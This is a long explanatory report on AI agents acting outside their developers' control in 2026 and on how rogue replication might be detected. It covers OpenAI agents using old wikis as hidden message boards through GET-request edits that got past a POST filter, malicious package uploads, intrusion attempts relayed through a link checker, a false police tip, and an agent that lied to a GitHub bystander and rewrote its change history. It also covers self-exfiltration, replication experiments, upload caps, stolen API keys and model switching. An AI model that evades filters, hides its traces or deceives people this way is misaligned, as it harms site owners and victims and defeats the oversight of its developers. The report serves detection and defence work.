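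OpenAI meant these agents to read the web but not write to it. A browser normally sends a GET request to open a page and a POST request to submit a form. Willison (2026), a software developer, infers in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* that OpenAI's filter blocked POST requests to most sites. But the wiki's old software also accepts edits contained in the address of a GET request. In a log of the agents' traffic, such an edit would look like a page visit unless someone read the whole address.

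The people running the wiki had a much clearer signal, because the agents made about 13,000 edits in the week from June 16. A moderator had removed the first posts as spam on June 2. By June 19 someone was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and an agent noticed and created a backup page with a name starting with ZZZ so that it would last longer. Deleting spam is usually sensible, but a moderator can do it without finding out who sent it.

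It is less clear when OpenAI found out. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on June 21, and 33 such addresses visited on June 26. The agents stopped on June 22, apart from a last burst on July 1 and 2. Von Arx and colleagues infer that OpenAI discovered the board and stepped in, which is plausible but rests on addresses and timing. Citing unnamed sources, Reuters reports that OpenAI officials learned of the episode some weeks before the researchers published on September 4. Both accounts could be true if the June visitors didn't tell those officials, much as the leaders who dealt with the Artifactory takeover hadn't heard about its message board.

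Von Arx and colleagues found the wiki in late August, while searching the web for unauthorized agents after the Hugging Face attack. They reasoned that an agent able to send only GET requests would need software that accepts writes by GET, so they asked the language model Kimi K3 which kinds of software do. Its answer included early wikis, and the program UseModWiki was second on its list of examples. DSEwiki runs on software from the same family. The deleted pages were still in the wiki's edit history, which keeps every edit longer than 64 characters.

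OpenAI confirmed on September 5 that its agents had used wikis as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026), so the attribution is firm. The agents had also called themselves OpenAI agents, but that alone would be weak evidence because agents in the honeypot experiments often gave false names. Von Arx and colleagues could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

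According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*, OpenAI had not disclosed the episode earlier because it classed it as misalignment, meaning unintended model behavior, and not as a security incident like the Hugging Face attack. It has promised a framework for reporting such behavior. Reuters reports that some people inside OpenAI, including legal advisers, resisted a wider investigation, but OpenAI denies that its legal team discouraged one. If OpenAI knew about the wiki on June 21, it knew 75 days before the public did.

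### An attack on RubyGems that puzzled security companies

RubyGems is the public repository where programmers download Ruby packages. Agents uploaded their first package there on May 5, and more than 2,000 on May 11 and 12. The RubyGems team stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious packages. Security companies studied the packages and named the campaign GemStuffer, but couldn't work out its purpose because the packages collected public information from British local government websites.

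*OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed cyber-attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) suggests that the uploaders were AI agents with web-lookup tasks much like those on the wiki. An agent that has to answer a question about a British council has a use for public information. Hundreds of the packages had "oai" in their names, and 15 gave "oai" as their author. An impostor could have chosen such names, but had little reason to in May, when nobody outside OpenAI knew that its agents did this kind of thing.

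The security companies had the same packages as Kitts and colleagues, and the names were visible, but they seem not to have considered that the uploader might be an agent working on an assigned task.

### Requests sent through a link checker

The website urlquery.net lets people check a suspicious link safely by opening it on the site's own computers and publishing a report of what it found. An agent can use the site to reach pages that its own network blocks. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), published by the research organization Transluce, identified about 30,000 scans that may have come from agents.

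The first scan that Cable and colleagues attribute to an agent with some confidence dates from March 6. The agent was looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics and first tried to fetch them from their source. When that failed, it tried a site that extracts the text of web pages, and finally it put a small program inside a web address. Cable and colleagues also found simpler attempts from November 2025 but are less sure that agents made them. The latest scans are from September 16, a week before they published.

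In May and June, agents also used the service to try to break into three data providers, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Cable and colleagues saw no sign that these attempts succeeded, but they couldn't see scans that users had marked as private. OpenAI evidently had more complete records. *OpenAI Breached Australia's Government Health Portal, PM Albanese Calls It 'Unacceptable'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent reached restricted files linked to a Medicare statistics portal in June, and that OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10. OpenAI says that the agent saw aggregate data and file names but no patient records. Cable and colleagues think that the two incidents probably overlap. If they do, the public traces didn't show that an intrusion had succeeded.

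The same data contain about 16,500 scans of a statistics site run by the UN's trade agency, UNCTAD. The site's logs would probably have recorded urlquery's addresses instead of the agents'. Rowan H-J traced the scans through the wikis in *OpenAI agents tried to bruteforce a UN website's API fields* (2026). Forty minutes after one scan, an agent created a wiki page listing the exact web addresses that the scans had used. The editors of that page and related ones came from 54 internet addresses, 45 of which had also been used to edit DSEwiki. OpenAI has since notified the agency, according to Arete News' *OpenAI ‘rogue AI’ incident tests safeguards debated at U.N* (2026).

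The table counts the delay up to publication, because the researchers don't always give the day on which they first recognized the agents.

| Where | First known trace | What the site noticed at the time | Published as agent activity | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSEwiki | May 24 | Spam, by June 2 | September 4 | 103 days |
| RubyGems | May 5 | An attack, by May 12 | September 11 | 129 days |
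| urlquery.net | March 6 | Nothing reported | September 23 | 201 days |
| UNCTAD | April 13 | Nothing reported | September 26 | 166 days |

All four discoveries came within 23 days of each other, but the first traces are up to 79 days apart, so the delay before discovery depended mostly on when people started looking. Each find gave the next searchers names, addresses and targets to look for. On September 30, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added two failed break-in attempts and a good deal of aggressive data collection to the known agent activity, drawing partly on the records of a Portuguese web archive. The researchers found no case in which the agents had obtained non-public information.

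### Companies that searched their own transcripts

Operators began searching their own records in July. OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack on July 21 and then widened its internal investigation, according to a machine-written summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026). Anthropic disclosed its own cases on July 30, and OpenAI and the UK's AI Security Institute each disclosed more on August 4. The dates suggest that the Hugging Face attack prompted the other searches too.

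Some of the activity in Anthropic's cases would have been visible to outsiders. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the cases to a misunderstanding with the outside testing company.

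Anthropic's first review covered about 141,000 test runs. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a later, far larger review, which found four incidents, all in tests built by the same partner. Reading 481 million transcripts at one minute each would take a person more than 900 years, so software has to do the first reading. A filter that wrongly flagged one transcript in 100,000 would still leave about 4,800 false alarms to check.

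Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a similar search of recent internal tests. Automated monitors looked for models that had exploited a flaw to leave their sandbox and for misconfigured sandboxes. In tests that used Anthropic's own sandbox software, they found no escapes to outside resources. They found several misconfigurations that models had used, but none led to a break-in elsewhere. Looking for misconfigurations matters because an agent with an open connection doesn't need to do anything that resembles an escape to reach outside systems.

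A review's findings depend on the question it starts with. The UK AI Security Institute had once analyzed 6,390 transcripts of its own tests, but it was looking for refusals, faulty tools and common ways models fail. However, reviewers can search transcripts again when a new question comes up.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes behavior that a search for break-ins could easily miss. Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

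In one July case, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to an October report in Fortune.

The police could hardly have found the agent themselves. One submitted form gives a website much less data than the minutes of scrolling and typing that bot detectors use, and people presumably send false tips too. Anthropic had the transcript, so the delay depended mainly on when it checked.

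Anthropic called the impact of these actions minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It has built a classifier that checks agents while they run. If a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. That could cut detection time from months to seconds for the behavior it covers, but it might miss an agent that has permission to browse and fills in the wrong form.

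### The bystander on GitHub

In one case that the AI Security Institute disclosed in August, an outsider did object at the time. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) describes an agent, running Claude Mythos 5, that tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub. It created fake accounts based on real people to lobby one of the project's maintainers. When a bystander flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied it, rewrote the history of its change to look harmless and posted in its own support from a second account.

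Anthropic assessed the incidents in its own tests and found that Claude had never tried to conceal evidence. Mythos 5 was involved in those incidents too, so a model that doesn't hide its traces in one test may still hide them in another, perhaps because someone has challenged it in the second. The bystander could see that the code was malicious just by reading it, but would have needed the institute's records to find out that an AI agent had written it during a government test.

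### Why the known cases are a poor sample

An incident becomes known only if its traces survive, someone searches the place where they are, and the searcher recognizes them. The number of known cases is therefore roughly:

known cases = all cases × share recorded × share of those searched × share of those recognized

If there are 20 known cases, the total is 160 if each of the three shares is one half, and 20,000 if each is one tenth. Nobody has measured any of these shares.

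Ecologists have a way to estimate how many fish are in a lake without catching them all. They catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Two teams searching for agents could do the same with websites:

all cases ≈ (cases found by team 1 × cases found by team 2) / cases found by both

If one team found 20 sites, the other found 15, and 5 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 60. The method requires the teams to search independently, and the researchers of September 2026 did not. Zenity Labs' *URL Laundering by Rogue Agents*, for example, reports close to 1,000 further messages, which its researchers found partly by looking up web addresses that agents in the first report had used. Teams that follow the same clues tend to find the same sites, so their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Neither team would find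 agents that left no public trace.

Searching for shared clues also affects whose agents are found. Most of the traced activity belongs to OpenAI. This may reflect how OpenAI trained and confined its agents, but researchers were also searching for OpenAI's naming habits and targets. Transluce's *Incident Investigations* lists an October finding that other developers' models (MiniMax, GLM and Grok) tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency during public benchmark runs. Agents that post heavily are also overrepresented, because thousands of posts on an abandoned wiki are easy to recognize once someone opens it, while three edits under an ordinary name on a busy wiki would probably pass for a person's.

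These cases show that agents can work in public for months without anyone outside their developer recognizing them, even when their names include their maker's initials. They can't be used to estimate how many others remain unfound. Some of the reported finds may be mistakes. By September 10, volunteers had listed at least 14 websites with likely agent activity, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the finds were a handful of posts, many had not been independently confirmed, and the agents' operator was unknown for most of the newer sites. An operator could confirm a find by locating the same posts in its own transcripts, if it kept them.

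## A model that copies itself out and runs on other servers

OpenAI and Anthropic could search for their agents' past activity because the companies controlled the models and had transcripts of the agents' work. A developer would lose that advantage if a model copied its own weights to computers outside the developer's control, which researchers call self-exfiltration.

As of early December 2026, there is no publicly known case of a model copying itself out and running on other servers outside experiments. Models have done it in experiments, usually because someone told them to or built a situation that invited it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, reports no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a copy that hid successfully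 would not be in the public record.

### Threat models that depend on hiding

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which copies of a model earn money, use it to buy computing power, make more copies and evade shutdown. This would take time because the copies have to earn money before they can multiply. A cloud company could switch off any customer it recognized as a rogue copy, so enough copies would have to stay unrecognized for months to keep replicating.

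In another threat model, the weights never leave the developer. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents "running autonomously without human knowledge or permission". Early in 2026, METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

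Part of METR's evidence came from a researcher who spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But monitors that could also read the researcher's notes, which stood in for a model's written reasoning, would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This finding is less reassuring if models' reasoning is becoming less visible, as AISI reported in December.

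METR's conclusion about large deployments also depends on someone investigating, and nobody was for most of the time that OpenAI's agents used their message boards. OpenAI had approved those agents to run, so they weren't a rogue deployment in METR's sense, but a rogue deployment could benefit from the same inattention.

Other threat models require much less secrecy. Redwood Research sorts possible AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. A model that sabotages its assigned work has to hide its intentions but not the fact that it is running. An attack that takes hours, like much of the July break-in at Hugging Face, has to stay hidden only for that long.

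A large enough population of copies might survive after being detected. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) consider small models that spread across household devices such as Android TV boxes. They expect such a replicator to be hard to shut down because it has no central point to switch off. Even if people found the first infected box quickly, they might be unable to clean the rest.

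### Five steps and their traces

A model would have to complete five steps to run independently for a long time. The table lists the main trace each step leaves.

| Step | Trace | Who could see it | Best detection method | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weights | A very large outgoing transfer | The developer | A cap on total outgoing data, with an alarm | The model is small, or its weights are already public |
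| Obtaining chips | New rentals, or a break-in | Cloud companies; owners of hijacked machines | Matching every running job to a known owner | The model fits on a device that nobody monitors |
| Paying | Accounts, identity documents, payments | Cloud and payment companies | Linking accounts that share details | The agent uses hijacked machines |
| Running continuously | Steady load, model-serving software | Whoever operates the machine | Comparing the load with the machine's purpose | Running models is the machine's normal job |
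| Acting on the world | Logins, messages, sales, attacks | Websites, clients, victims | Linking repeated actions across sites | The agent acts rarely, or its work looks ordinary |

A rogue deployment inside the developer's own network skips the first and third steps. A model with public weights can also skip the first step.

### How long a copy takes

The time needed to move a model depends on its size and the speed of the connection:

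time in seconds = 8 × parameters × bytes per parameter / bits per second

The 8 in the formula converts bytes to bits. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 100 Mbit/s (100 million bits per second), the transfer takes 80,000 seconds, about 22 hours. The table applies the formula to smaller models too.

| What moves | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
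| A trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 TB | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model | 119 GB | 2.6 hours | 16 minutes |
| 27 billion parameters, one byte each | 27 GB | 36 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| 9 billion parameters, half a byte each | 4.5 GB | 6 minutes | 36 seconds |
| A harness and its instructions, without a model | 10 MB (assumed) | 0.8 seconds | 0.08 seconds |

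Data centers often have much faster connections. At 100 Gbit/s, a terabyte transfers in 80 seconds, so the model's size gives its developer almost no time to react unless the developer limits the transfer speed.

### Upload limits

An upload limit caps how much data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. The weights are enormous and the model's replies are small, so a limit should be able to stop the weights from being copied out without much affecting the replies.

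Suppose a service sends 100 million replies a day, averaging 2,000 bytes each, for a total of 200 GB. If the developer caps the total at 220 GB a day, a model copying itself out would have only the spare 20 GB a day and would need 50 days to send a terabyte. The cap has to cover all the servers together, because a thousand servers with separate allowances of 1 GB a day could release the whole terabyte in a day.

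Compressing the model makes the limit less effective. Developers routinely store models at lower precision to run them more cheaply, with some loss of quality. At half a byte per parameter, copying the model takes 25 days instead of 50.

A copy slow enough to stay under the cap doesn't trigger the alarm, so other monitoring has to catch it during the delay the cap creates. A monitor with a 2% chance of noticing the leak each day would have a 64% chance of catching it within 50 days and a 40% chance within 25. Those chances would be lower if the monitor tended to miss the leak for the same reason each day.

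Developers also have to move weights themselves, for example to a new data center. For this they need a route that is exempt from the cap on outside traffic, which they must then guard. A developer that trains a model without internet access, as OpenAI now does for frontier models, can set the cap to zero during training. A model that serves customers has to send them responses, so its cap must be above zero.

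### Chips and the money to rent them

A terabyte of weights needs at least 13 chips with 80 GB of memory each, not counting the memory the model uses while it runs. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) puts the rent for two such chips, Nvidia H100s, at $5 to $8 an hour. At that rate, 13 would cost about $285,000 to $456,000 a year. A 27-billion-parameter model needs only one A100, an older chip, at about $9,000 to $18,000 a year. Many small companies spend that much, so a cloud company would have little reason to find the bill suspicious.

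Somebody has to open an account to rent cloud servers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stated in February that models could not reliably pass the identity checks that cloud companies use. The models AISI tested did best at obtaining computing power and money, which seems to conflict with that finding. But AISI tests simplified versions of these tasks, so the two findings may both be right.

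Income is another problem for a rogue copy. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026), a paper on agents that would pay their own running costs, notes that today's agents typically depend on computing power provided by a human operator. That may be changing, since people have started using OpenClaw agents for trading and freelance work. The need for ongoing payments can help with detection. A copy that rents chips for a year needs a working payment method every month, and if it earns the rent itself, it has customers who might complain.

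Hijacking a server avoids the rent, but the owner of an expensive GPU server probably wants to use it and would notice if something else occupied the memory. Air and colleagues think the hardest part of replication in the wild is probably finding GPU servers that an agent can reach and break into, since few internet-facing servers have suitable chips.

Inside a developer's own network, chips are plentiful and nobody is billed for using them. If a developer has 100,000 chips and a rogue deployment uses 16, total use rises by 0.016%, which is far too little to notice on a chart. The developer needs to know which job is running on each chip and who approved it. A central list of running models, like OpenAI's, would help.

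### RepliBench and the skills it measures

Discussions of whether models could manage these steps usually start with RepliBench, which AISI published in 2025. It divides replication into four areas: obtaining resources, getting the weights out, installing them on new machines, and persisting there. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks of a financial service.

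According to Air and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a pass@10 score above 50% on 15 of RepliBench's 20 task families. Pass@10 is the chance of at least one success in ten attempts, so a model that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts scores about 50%. The score ignores failed attempts, but on a real cloud, one success in ten would come with nine rejected applications or failed logins that someone could find.

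AISI later reported results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models were weakest at installing themselves and keeping access. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate or would try to.

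### Replication from end to end

RepliBench tests the skills separately. Air and colleagues, from Palisade Research, tested them in sequence:

1. The agent gets the address of a website with one security flaw and a prompt telling it to break in and copy itself.
2. It finds the flaw and uses it to get a login for the server.
3. It copies the weights and a harness to the server, or has a second agent do it.
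4. It starts the software that runs the model and checks that the copy answers.

The table leaves out runs in which the model refused.

| Model | Runs | Full control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 30 | 9 (19%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 25 | 4 (13%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |

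Claude Opus's success rate rose from 6% to 81% in nine months. Almost all of the improvement was at the copying stage, since both versions could already break in. Neither had access to its own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. A chain of copies that began with Opus 4.6 would therefore continue with Qwen, which had a 19% success rate.

In a separate demonstration, Air and colleagues started Qwen3.6-27B on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to machines in the US, Finland and India, and each new copy attacked the next machine using a different flaw. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

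These results show that open-weight models can break into easy targets and run copies of themselves there. They provide little evidence about whether the models could avoid detection. The servers had no firewalls or intrusion detection, stored their login details where a visitor could get them, and already had suitable chips. Air and colleagues acknowledge these limitations. For every 16 working copies, Qwen3.6-27B left 12 servers that it fully controlled but on which no copy ran. In a real attack, the owners of those 12 servers would also have traces of the intrusion in their logs.

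### Results from October 2026

Zhou and Freeman, writing for Anthropic, report that in simplified tests, replication end to end is possible for GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation, and for stronger models. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer complete many of the individual steps but make mistakes when combining them. One 9-billion-parameter model got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Zhou and Freeman project that small models will reach GLM-5.2's level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their historical rate.

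Critics responded that the experiments were simplified and did not show self-replication, and that the controlling model ran elsewhere, according to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026). The objection about the controlling model is the most serious. If a capable model on a server installs the copy, the experiment shows that a TV box can run a copy, but not that the copy could infect another box. The objection doesn't refute Zhou and Freeman's own claim that small models may be months away from doing this.

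*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review from the same month, calls the evidence on autonomous replication speculative and conflicting. It counts a 2025 study by Pan and colleagues as weak evidence that models can replicate, and the RepliBench paper, also from 2025, as weak evidence against. Air and colleagues report that a 32-billion-parameter model in the Pan study copied itself in 70% of attempts when it already had access to the target. Neither study involved sustained replication past realistic obstacles such as acquiring resources and evading detection. Palisade's chain of three copies goes further than either study, but it didn't include those obstacles.

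### Whether a model would try

Some of the disagreement comes from definitions. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) defines self-replication as deploying "a complete, functional replica" on other machines without human supervision. AISI's definition also requires that nobody explicitly prompted the model to do it. Palisade's agents meet the first definition but not the second.

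Models have tried to copy themselves out without being directly asked to, but in contrived situations. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues in which Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials. The researchers had first trained it on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without such triggers, the rate was 0.5%. METR, which also studied incidents at the four developers, knew of no agent that had taken egregious steps to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The agents it studied often deceived people or overstepped their bounds, but they did so to finish a hard task or appear to have finished it.

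A person who deliberately launches a replicating agent removes this uncertainty. Air and colleagues note that every model that copied its own weights in their tests is publicly available.

### How fast defenders would have to be

Concealment doesn't have to last forever for a population of copies to grow. Suppose each copy attacks one server after another until someone removes it. The average number of new copies it makes is:

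new copies per copy = p × L / t

Here p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, L is how long the copy survives, and t is the time per attempt. The population grows if the result is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

Palisade's copies took 30 to 60 minutes each. If each attempt took an hour and succeeded 33% of the time, as Qwen3.6-27B's did, defenders would have to remove the average copy within three hours to keep the number of copies from growing. Air and colleagues cite a median detection time of ten days for companies, which would be long enough for each copy to make about 80 new ones. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded only 6% of the time against its third target, which would give defenders about 17 hours.

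These numbers are far too pessimistic for today's internet because they assume an endless supply of servers that have GPUs and are as vulnerable as Palisade's. They still suggest that the shortage of suitable targets currently does more to prevent growth than the speed of detection does.

Household devices are the opposite case, with many targets but slow copying. Zhou and Freeman expect a doubling time of days. If it were three days, the number of copies would fall only if owners cleaned an infected device within 4.3 days on average (the doubling time divided by the natural logarithm of 2), but few people ever inspect a device such as a TV box.

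### The case that copies could hide

A self-replicating agent leaves signals: large file transfers, unusual GPU use, new model-serving processes and network scans. Air and colleagues list them, and then give four reasons why detection is hard in practice:

- The agents used several different ways to transfer the weights, so there is no single pattern to search for.
- Each copy had different folders, startup scripts and settings.
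- Companies that work with AI transfer large models and run them on GPUs every day.
- New copies appear faster than people can investigate the old ones.

The overlap with ordinary work seems the strongest of these reasons, because cloud companies sell rented servers that run open-weight models around the clock. The first two matter less, because a 119 GB transfer is large no matter which program is used.

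### The case that evidence accumulates

The opposing argument is that more copies mean more chances for one to be recognized. If each copy has a 1% chance per month of being recognized, a single copy has an 89% chance of lasting a year, but the chance that 1,000 copies all last even one month is about 1 in 23,000. At least one copy in a population large enough to matter will almost certainly be recognized, so the disagreement is about whether finding one copy leads to the others.

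Investigators could link the copies to one another in several ways. In Palisade's chain, each copy logged in to the next machine and passed on the same prompt, so the records on one machine would point to the machines before and after it. Copies may also share payment details if they rent servers, or clients if they sell work.

Only a closed model's developer and its partners have a legitimate reason to hold its weights, so finding them anywhere else is strong evidence of an unauthorized copy. Even one confirmed match would justify an urgent investigation. Thousands of people hold the weights of an open model, so finding them on a server does not show that the copy is unauthorized.

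METR's finding about large deployments also supports this side, but it doesn't apply directly beyond a developer's own machines. A developer can search all of those machines and stop them, whereas evidence from outside is spread across many cloud companies, payment companies and victims, each of which may have seen only one unremarkable customer or one failed login. In July, OpenAI and Hugging Face each held part of the evidence for days before they compared it.

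On current evidence, a few copies of a modest model could probably stay hidden for a long time, but a large number of frontier-sized copies probably could not. Nobody has tested either claim with agents that were trying to hide.

### What small models change

Small models weaken most of the signals that the second argument relies on. A 4.5 GB model is no bigger than a film and can run without a rented chip. An upload limit designed to stop a terabyte transfer would barely slow it. In one of Anthropic's experiments, researchers ran a small model across 15 cheap Android TV boxes.

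But a small model can do less while it stays hidden. It makes more mistakes, and each failed attempt to break in or earn money gives someone another chance to notice it. It may also be too slow to do much with the hardware it gets. Small models are becoming less limited in these ways, so an argument that relies on the size of today's frontier models could soon be out of date.

Upload limits protect a developer's best weights but not open weights, which an agent can download elsewhere. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, without any suggestion to do so. Air and colleagues saw this most often with Claude Opus 4.6. The developer would then see no unusual upload on its network, and Hugging Face would record one more download of a popular model.

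### Agents that never move their weights

An agent can also keep running elsewhere without copying the model's weights. Its harness, instructions and memory might fit in a few megabytes, and with a stolen API key it can call the same model from any cheap server. Neither an upload limit nor a search for unexplained GPU use would catch this.

In exchange, the agent depends on a company that can read its requests and cut it off. Defenders are much better placed than they would be against a copy on private hardware, though attackers have used stolen keys for weeks.

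Revoking the agent's key stops it only if it can't find another model. *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* (Collins, 2026) reports that the testing lab Irregular observed agents changing their underlying model without being told to. An agent that did this after losing access could continue with the same memory and goals on another provider's model or an open-weight one. The first provider would see the requests stop and might reasonably conclude that the agent had stopped too.

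## Proposals to search for agents that no one has reported

Companies monitor their own systems and model providers monitor their own customers, so it is unclear who should look for an agent that has lost its operator or never had one. A victim may notice a break-in, but an agent that rents a server with money it earns from ordinary work may have no victim to notice it.

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, interviewed 14 specialists about detecting unauthorized AI agents from outside. They reported in June that no institution was combining the evidence a search would need, such as network traffic and payment records. Cloud and model companies hold much of this evidence, but it was other organizations that monitored for this kind of risk.

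The closest thing to a public body responsible for finding unreported agents is a state office that receives AI incident reports. California has one, and New York's starts receiving reports in January 2027. Under the reporting laws, these offices collect and review reports, so they depend on someone else to find the agent.

Some searching happens outside government. The researchers who found the wikis acted on their own initiative. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, runs a Loss of Control Observatory, which collects conversations with AI systems that users have posted online and has documented hundreds of incidents. This method can't find an agent that has no user to post its conversations.

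Work on emergency response suggests why finding the agent matters. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue agents. Identifying the attacker emerged as a key need. Vermeer, also at RAND, examined drastic measures the United States could take alone and at short notice against a rogue AI anywhere in the world, including an electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion. Each had significant limitations and risks. A government that knew which servers the agent was using would have much milder options, such as asking the hosting company to switch them off.

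### A plan for detecting attackers' agents

The May 2026 paper by Mittelsteadt and colleagues contains the most detailed proposals. It deals with agents operated by human attackers, but most of its measures would also apply to an agent with no human operator.

The paper identifies scale as a third challenge, after agents' varied behavior and the splitting of attacks between models. Agents could run sophisticated attacks on many industries at once, while the organizations that share warnings are mostly divided by industry and country. Security teams are already overloaded. A study cited in the paper found that a security operations center receives an average of 4,484 alerts a day and never reviews 67% of them.

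The paper proposes five measures:

| Measure | Who would act | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers for agents | Governments, standards bodies, infrastructure operators, companies that provide agents | Products exist; no measured effect on detection |
| AI that sorts security alerts | AI companies, defenders, researchers | Analysts finished investigations 45–61% faster in controlled tests |
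| Honeypots for agents | Governments and philanthropists as funders; existing honeypot operators | Small deployments, such as Palisade's |
| A standard format for alerts about agents | AI industry groups or standards bodies | Only a proposal |
| A global exchange for signals about attacking agents | Governments, AI companies, cloud companies | Only a proposal, modeled on an existing exchange |

Alert sorting has the best evidence. In one simulated exercise, an AI assistant cut the average response time from eight hours to 90 minutes and halved the number of alerts that people had to review. But Mittelsteadt and colleagues acknowledge that independent evaluations in real operations are scarce. An attacker could also plant text that misleads the sorting model. At Hugging Face in July, a language model sorted the alerts, but the system apparently underrated their severity and paged nobody.

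Mittelsteadt and colleagues also cite modeling which suggests that even modest improvements in detection could sharply reduce attackers' success. A simplified version of the argument goes as follows. Suppose an attacker has to get past several barriers and can retry after each failure until someone notices and expels it. If an attempt succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt leads to expulsion with probability d, the chance of getting past one barrier is:

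s / (s + (1 − s) × d)

If s is 10% and d is 1%, the attacker has a 65% chance of getting past five barriers in a row. Raising d to 5% reduces that to 16%. The result depends on defenders acting on what they notice, which OpenAI failed to do on June 27.

### Honeypot networks and shared fingerprints

A network of decoys would reveal agents that attack many targets, and possibly which models and harnesses they use. The chance of detecting an agent depends heavily on the number of decoys. IPv4 has about 3.7 billion usable public addresses. If an agent probes a million of them at random, it has about a 0.3% chance of hitting at least one of ten decoys, the number of addresses Palisade used. With 10,000 decoys, the chance is about 93%.

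Few organizations would pay for 10,000 decoys that mostly protect others, which is a reason to treat honeypots as public infrastructure. Large cloud companies are an exception. Amazon already runs a decoy network called MadPot across its infrastructure. The paper's cheapest recommendation is for existing operators like Amazon to start collecting data on agents.

Even the large network would almost certainly miss an agent that chose its targets carefully. An agent that probed only 1,000 addresses would again have about a 0.3% chance of hitting a decoy. A rogue copy that funded itself through freelance work might never probe any addresses.

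Operators could share the fingerprints they collect, so that a company under attack could recognize an agent that had hit a decoy the day before. They would have to share them quickly, because Mittelsteadt and colleagues expect agents' signatures to last less time than those of conventional attacks. They would also have to keep the design of their decoys secret, since agents can learn to recognize a published design.

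The specialists whom Bollinger and colleagues interviewed trusted what an agent does more than its speed or timing, which are easy to imitate. One sign they endorsed was a mismatch between ability and goal, such as an intruder using the skills of a state's hackers for something trivial. Three weeks after the paper appeared, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. The sign fits that case well, but a victim can use it only after working out what the intruder wants.

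### Checks on cloud customers

A cloud company could verify customers' identities before renting them powerful chips, as banks do before opening an account. Mittelsteadt and colleagues suggest that financial regulators could extend existing identity rules to verify the link between an agent and the person responsible for it.

Such checks would mainly affect agents that try to rent computing power themselves, and in February models still struggled with existing checks. An agent could get around stricter checks by using a stolen identity, hijacking a server or finding a person willing to open the account.

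Strict checks also turn away honest customers. If ten of a company's million customers are rogue agents, a check that wrongly rejects one honest customer in 1,000 would reject about 1,000 honest customers to stop at most ten agents. Checking only the 10,000 largest customers would reduce the wrongful rejections to about ten, but it would probably miss an agent running a 27-billion-parameter model, because such a model needs only one older chip.

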